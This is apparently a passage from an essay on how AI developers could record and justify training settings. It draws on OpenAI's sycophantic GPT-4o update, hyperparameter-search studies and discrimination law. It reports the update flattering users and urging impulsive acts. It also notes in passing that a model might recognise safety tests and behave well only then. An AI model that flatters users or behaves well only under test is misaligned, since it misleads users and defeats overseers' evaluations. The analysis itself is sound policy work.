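The computation threshold may also matter less than legislators expected. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including models that advanced the frontier. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, so a model's legal status can depend on how the developer adds these up. Anthropic's system cards still refer to a compliance framework. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic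 assesses risks under that framework and raises its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low". The card attributes the change to recent incidents but gives no information about which training choices might have contributed to them.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

An update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It first published a brief explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), and then an unusually detailed account of what went wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

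The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Let the total reward be

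R = (main reward) + w · (user feedback),

where w is the weight of the feedback. A frank answer scores 0.9 on the main reward and 0.5 on feedback, and a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. The frank answer has the higher total when w is below 0.5, and the flattering one when w is above 0.5. At w = 0.6 the totals are 1.20 and 1.24.

The weight w is a hyperparameter, but the new reward changed the objective, and a more flattering model may have fitted it better. This was therefore not a case of two models fitting the same objective equally well. The update is closer to the skin-cancer classifier that relied on doctors' ink marks, where the training signal favoured the wrong solution.

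OpenAI's sycophantic update resembles underspecification in that a sycophantic model and an acceptable one could both have passed the company's tests. Offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update because the other results were good. It later called this the wrong decision.

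OpenAI did not publish the weight of any reward signal, the learning rate, the strength of any KL penalty or the length of training. Any of these could have affected how far the model moved towards flattery, so outsiders cannot trace the behaviour to a particular setting. Even OpenAI was tentative, writing that each change "may have played a part".

Separating the effects of the three changes that OpenAI named would require training eight versions of the model, one for each combination of changes. Training each version with five seeds would take 40 runs. Only OpenAI has the base model, reward models and user feedback needed for this.

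OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release and to publish known limitations with each update, but it made no such promise about training settings. If it made a similar update to a newer model today, the European code would require it to revise its documentation for relevant changes. OpenAI could name the new reward signal in the form's description of training and still leave out the weight given to it.

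## How a developer could record and justify training settings

Recording, justifying and publishing a training setting are separate tasks, and a developer can stop after the first or second. Recording a weight decay, for example, means saving the value used and the other values tried. Justifying it means comparing the models those values produce and giving a reason to prefer one. Publishing means letting outsiders see the record, the reason or both. Recording takes little extra work because training software already logs most settings. Justifying a setting requires extra training runs, and publishing can expose a company's trade secrets.

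### Recording the search

Readers who see only a final value cannot tell whether the developer tried two others or two hundred. In *Show Your Work* (2019), Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 conference on language processing. Of these, 74 percent reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10 percent reported the number of trials and 8 percent the range of values searched. None of the 50 reported everything on the researchers' checklist, which also includes the method of choosing values to try and the criterion for picking the winner.

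The number of trials can decide which method looks better. When Dodge and colleagues compared two text classifiers, the simpler one had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than 10 trials and the neural network with more. They therefore recommend reporting the expected best score after n trials,

E[best of n] = Σ v · (P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ),

where the sum runs over the observed scores v, and P(V ≤ v) is the share of trials that scored v or less. If three trials score 70, 80 and 90, the formula gives 80 for one trial and 84.4 for two. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, showed that this estimate is biased and tends to be too low. The formula can count the same trial twice, and using only pairs of different trials gives 86.7. But a follow-up, *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues,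 2021), compared three estimators and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better.

The range of values searched can matter even more. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, trained an image classifier with several optimizers. When they tuned only the learning rate, SGD was more accurate than Adam, and the result looked statistically solid. The two were equally accurate when they also tuned ε, the small constant that prevents division by zero in Adam, and that result looked solid too.

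A further search settled on values of ε between 10¹⁰ and 10¹². Adam's update is η·m/(√v + ε), where m is the average of past gradients and v the average of their squares. When ε is much larger than √v, the update is approximately (η/ε)·m, which is SGD with momentum. Adam therefore caught up with SGD because the two update rules had become nearly the same. A record that lists "Adam" without ε may not identify the update rule.

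Cooper and colleagues recommend keeping a log of everything needed to repeat a hyperparameter search, including the code, seeds and search ranges, and explaining how the researchers chose the ranges. As a rule of thumb, a range should extend far enough that performance starts to get worse. They also suggest checking whether a conclusion holds when the trials are resampled. They ran 200 random trials per optimizer and repeatedly drew small samples from them. In 79 percent of the samples, SGD did not beat Adam. A researcher who required 75 percent agreement would conclude that SGD does not beat Adam, but one who required 80 percent would draw no conclusion.

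Some conferences require a reproducibility checklist. Cooper and colleagues completed one for their paper, and it includes a question on whether the authors specified training details such as hyperparameters and "how they were chosen". They answered yes and referred to the appendix. An author who had simply copied a default could give the same answer.

All these proposals concern performance, so a developer could follow every one of them and still miss differences in behaviour.

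### Testing what held-out scores miss

D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests for this, and describe three kinds:

- *Stratified tests* compare performance across groups within the data, such as patients with different skin types.
- *Shifted tests* use data that differ from the training data in a known way. Ten classifiers of eye disease differed only in seed. Two of them gave similarly reliable probabilities on images from the four types of camera used in training, but differed markedly on a fifth type.
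- *Contrastive tests* change one input and check whether the output changes as it should. In the kidney-injury study, the researchers shifted the recorded time of day and removed some blood tests. Two models that differed only in seed changed their decisions, mostly about different patients.

A developer could run such tests on the model trained with each candidate setting. D'Amour and colleagues expect that varying the optimizer, batch size and learning rate as well as the seed would reveal far more equally good models than varying the seed alone.

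Using a default setting does not replace testing. In one experiment, 1,000 genetic models predicted pressure inside the eye, each using a different selection from groups of nearly interchangeable genetic variants. The selection made by a standard tool did slightly better than the others on British participants, but no better on participants from other backgrounds. Averaging all the models that fit equally well is also risky, because some of them may be bad.

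The main difficulty is deciding what to test. Results on different stress tests were often only weakly correlated, so a model that passes one may fail another. D'Amour and colleagues therefore favour tests built for each application over a fixed set of benchmarks. Building such tests is harder for a general-purpose language model, which has thousands of applications. They also do not say how many settings a developer should compare, how close two scores must be to count as tied, or how to record the final choice.

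*TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) combines the two kinds of information in templates for the technical documentation required by the EU AI Act. Its model template covers hyperparameters, tuning, regularisation, stress tests and tests for bias. Each version is a fixed record of the system at a particular time, so a reader can trace a change in behaviour to a change in training. The paper's description of the template mentions no field for candidate models that were nearly chosen, or for why the developer preferred one of them.

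### A duty to look for alternatives

American discrimination law suggests why a developer might owe someone that reason. Under disparate impact doctrine, a plaintiff first shows that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. The business can then defend the practice as necessary. Even if that defense succeeds, the plaintiff can win by identifying an alternative that serves the same purpose with less harm.

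Suppose a lender has 50 male and 50 female applicants, and 30 of each would repay a loan. Model A approves 40 men, including all 30 who would repay, and 20 women, all of whom would repay. Model B approves 30 men and 30 women, and 25 of those approved in each group would repay. Each model makes 20 mistakes in 100 decisions, so both are 80 percent accurate, but model A approves twice as many men as women.

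Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that a lender can hardly call a model necessary if it could have found a comparable, less discriminatory one with reasonable effort. They would require the lender to show that it searched reasonably, because it has the data and already tests many models during development. A fairer model that the lender found and rejected could be evidence against it. They also warn courts not to simply accept a company's own definition of performance, since a narrow enough definition would rule out every alternative.

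Such searches can work. Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to approve loans, agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for non-Hispanic white applicants. It then tried every subset of the model's input features, as well as different hyperparameters, and found alternative models with smaller disparities and comparable performance.

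Black and colleagues proposed that the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopt the duty to search, but the legal basis for it has since weakened. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reports that the Federal Trade Commission has stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has cut back its fair-lending rule. In October, Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced a lawsuit against that change. It was the second, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

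The doctrine covers employment, housing and credit, where courts can compare how often each group is selected. There is no comparable measure of a language model's goals, but the same reasoning applies. If two models perform equally well, a developer cannot use performance to justify choosing the one that behaves worse.

### An example of a record

Here is what a record for one weight-decay value might look like, with invented numbers. The developer plans to train a model with 7 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. It first trains small models with a tenth of the parameters on a tenth of the data, so each takes about 1 percent of the main run's compute.

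| Weight decay | Mean held-out loss | Instruction-following score after fine-tuning on code (range) | Harmful answers after safety training (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.812 | Not tested | Not tested |
| 0.1 | 2.803 | 0.52 (0.50–0.54) | 8.1% (6.8–9.4%) |
| 0.2 | 2.801 | 0.55 (0.53–0.57) | 7.6% (6.4–8.8%) |
| 0.4 | 2.804 | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 7.4% (6.2–8.6%) |
| 0.8 | 2.819 | Not tested | Not tested |

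The record itself could then be short:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alternatives tried | Five values around the usual default of 0.1, extended until the loss rose at both ends |
| Seeds | Three per value; losses of repeat runs differed by up to 0.002 |
| Selection rule, written before the runs | Values within 0.005 of the lowest mean loss are tied. Among these, choose the one that keeps the most instruction-following, unless it gives clearly more harmful answers. |
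| Near-tied candidates | 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 |
| Behavioural tests | Both tests on all nine models from the tied values |
| Choice and reason | 0.4, because it forgets less and the differences in harmful answers are within the range of repeat runs |
| Value in the main run | 0.8, with half the learning rate of the small runs |
| Remaining doubt | Few seeds, no test of the model's goals, and the ranking may change at full size |

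A developer who looked only at loss would have picked 0.2, which had a loss 0.003 lower. The case for 0.4 is reasonable but not strong. All three of its instruction-following scores are higher than all three for 0.2, but if the two values made no difference, one or the other would still have the three highest scores a tenth of the time by chance.

Trying five values with three seeds each takes 15 runs, which add 15 percent to the main run's compute. Fine-tuning and tests add a little more. If the developer would have tried the five values once anyway, the extra compute is only 10 percent. For a $100 million training run, that is still $10 million for one setting, so nobody will do this for every line of a configuration file. Using 0.1 percent of the main run's compute for each run, instead of 1 percent, would cut the total to 1.5 percent, but if the developer shrank model and data equally,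 the models would be about a thirtieth of the final size.

### Whether small runs predict large ones

The best value for a small model may be wrong for a large one. To adjust for this, developers often use a rule called μP, which divides Adam's learning rate by m when the network becomes m times wider. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found that whether the best learning rate carries over to a wider network depends on how the weight decay is set.

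In AdamW, weight decay shrinks each weight by a fraction ηλ per step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. This shrinkage eventually balances the growth from gradient updates, and the size of each update relative to the weights is then proportional to √(ηλ). If a developer makes a network four times wider and cuts η to a quarter, the relative size of the updates halves unless λ is multiplied by four. When Kosson and colleagues trained language models with up to a billion parameters, the best learning rate carried over well to wider models only when they raised λ in this way.

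This is why the example record gives a weight decay of 0.8 for the main run. The main run's learning rate is half that of the small runs, so the weight decay has to double to keep the product of the two the same. A weight decay of 0.8 did badly in the small runs, but their higher learning rate made the product twice as large. A record that listed only "weight decay 0.8" would mislead anyone who compared it with the sweep.

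Kosson and colleagues call the idea behind such rules a heuristic without guarantees, and their experiments concern the best learning rate, not behaviour. The reversal between Muon and AdamW in Li and colleagues' pretraining experiments suggests that behaviour may carry over less well. A developer can run the sweep at two sizes to check whether the same value is best at both, then repeat the behavioural tests on checkpoints from the main run. If the ranking changes, the small runs are weak evidence, and the developer should record the change.

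### Settings that act together

Testing one setting at a time can also mislead. According to the formula for relative updates, raising the weight decay at a fixed learning rate has much the same effect on these updates as raising the learning rate, so a sweep over weight decay partly repeats a sweep over learning rate. Testing every combination of five learning rates and five weight decays with three seeds would take 75 runs, or 75 percent of the main compute.

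Random search takes less compute than a grid search. Fifteen runs with randomly drawn pairs of values cover 15 values of each setting, and Dodge and colleagues note that random sampling works better than a regular grid in most searches. The developer would still need a few repeat runs to measure the effect of the seed.

A few extra runs can sometimes rule out a particular interaction. In another digit-recognition experiment by Pascanu and colleagues, Adam led to much more forgetting than Shampoo. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not reduce the forgetting, so too high a learning rate was probably not the cause.

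### Choosing by safety tests

If a developer picks the candidate with the best safety score, part of that score will be luck. If 15 models are equally safe and the test has a random error of one point, the best score will be about 1.7 points better than the average. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of learning-rate schedules showed that such an advantage can largely disappear when the test has more questions.

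The standard remedy is to hold back a second set of tests from the selection and report the winner's score on those. This removes the effect of luck from the reported score, but it doesn't help if a model recognises tests and behaves well only then, since it could recognise the second set too. Repeated selection could even favour such models. The developer should therefore record which tests influenced the choice and reserve at least one different kind of test, such as examining the model's internal activity, to check the result.

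### Trade secrets and legal risk

Some people who tried the TechOps templates worried about giving away intellectual property. Lucaj and colleagues replied that a company can describe a model's type and architecture without disclosing business-critical information such as "fine-tuning strategies or optimization methods". Documentation that followed this advice would leave out many of the settings discussed here.

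Leaving out some settings makes sense for a public document, but a company can keep a complete record and show it only to a regulator. The European form already works this way, though it has no field for most settings. A confidential record would have been useful after the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Its main weakness is that independent researchers cannot check it. The developer could at least publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the record, which would reveal none of its contents but let a regulator confirm later that nobody had altered it.

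A detailed record also creates legal risk. If a model causes harm and the record shows that the developer rejected a safer candidate with the same loss, a plaintiff could use it as evidence. Companies might respond by not looking for alternatives. Black and colleagues' proposal would count the failure to search against the company too, but that works only where the law requires a search.

### Filling in forms without insight

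Lucaj and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners, two of whom did not see why anyone should document hyperparameters. The researchers answered that a loan model tuned only for predictive accuracy might approve fewer people from marginalised groups. They concede that thorough documentation takes time and may be hard to maintain. They found that developers would mainly log what their software generates automatically. Software can log a hyperparameter's value, the seed and the loss, but developers have to record their reason for choosing that value themselves, if they had one.

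Lucaj and colleagues suggest that technical and legal staff review the documents together at each stage. Another safeguard is to require testable entries, such as "Values from 0.1 to 0.4 give the same loss, and the model forgets less at 0.4," rather than "We used 0.1 because it is standard." A regulator with access to the code and data could repeat one of the small runs for about 1 percent of the cost of the main run.

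The form should also accept "default, not tested" as an answer. Developers would then have less reason to invent a justification, and regulators would learn which settings nobody had examined.
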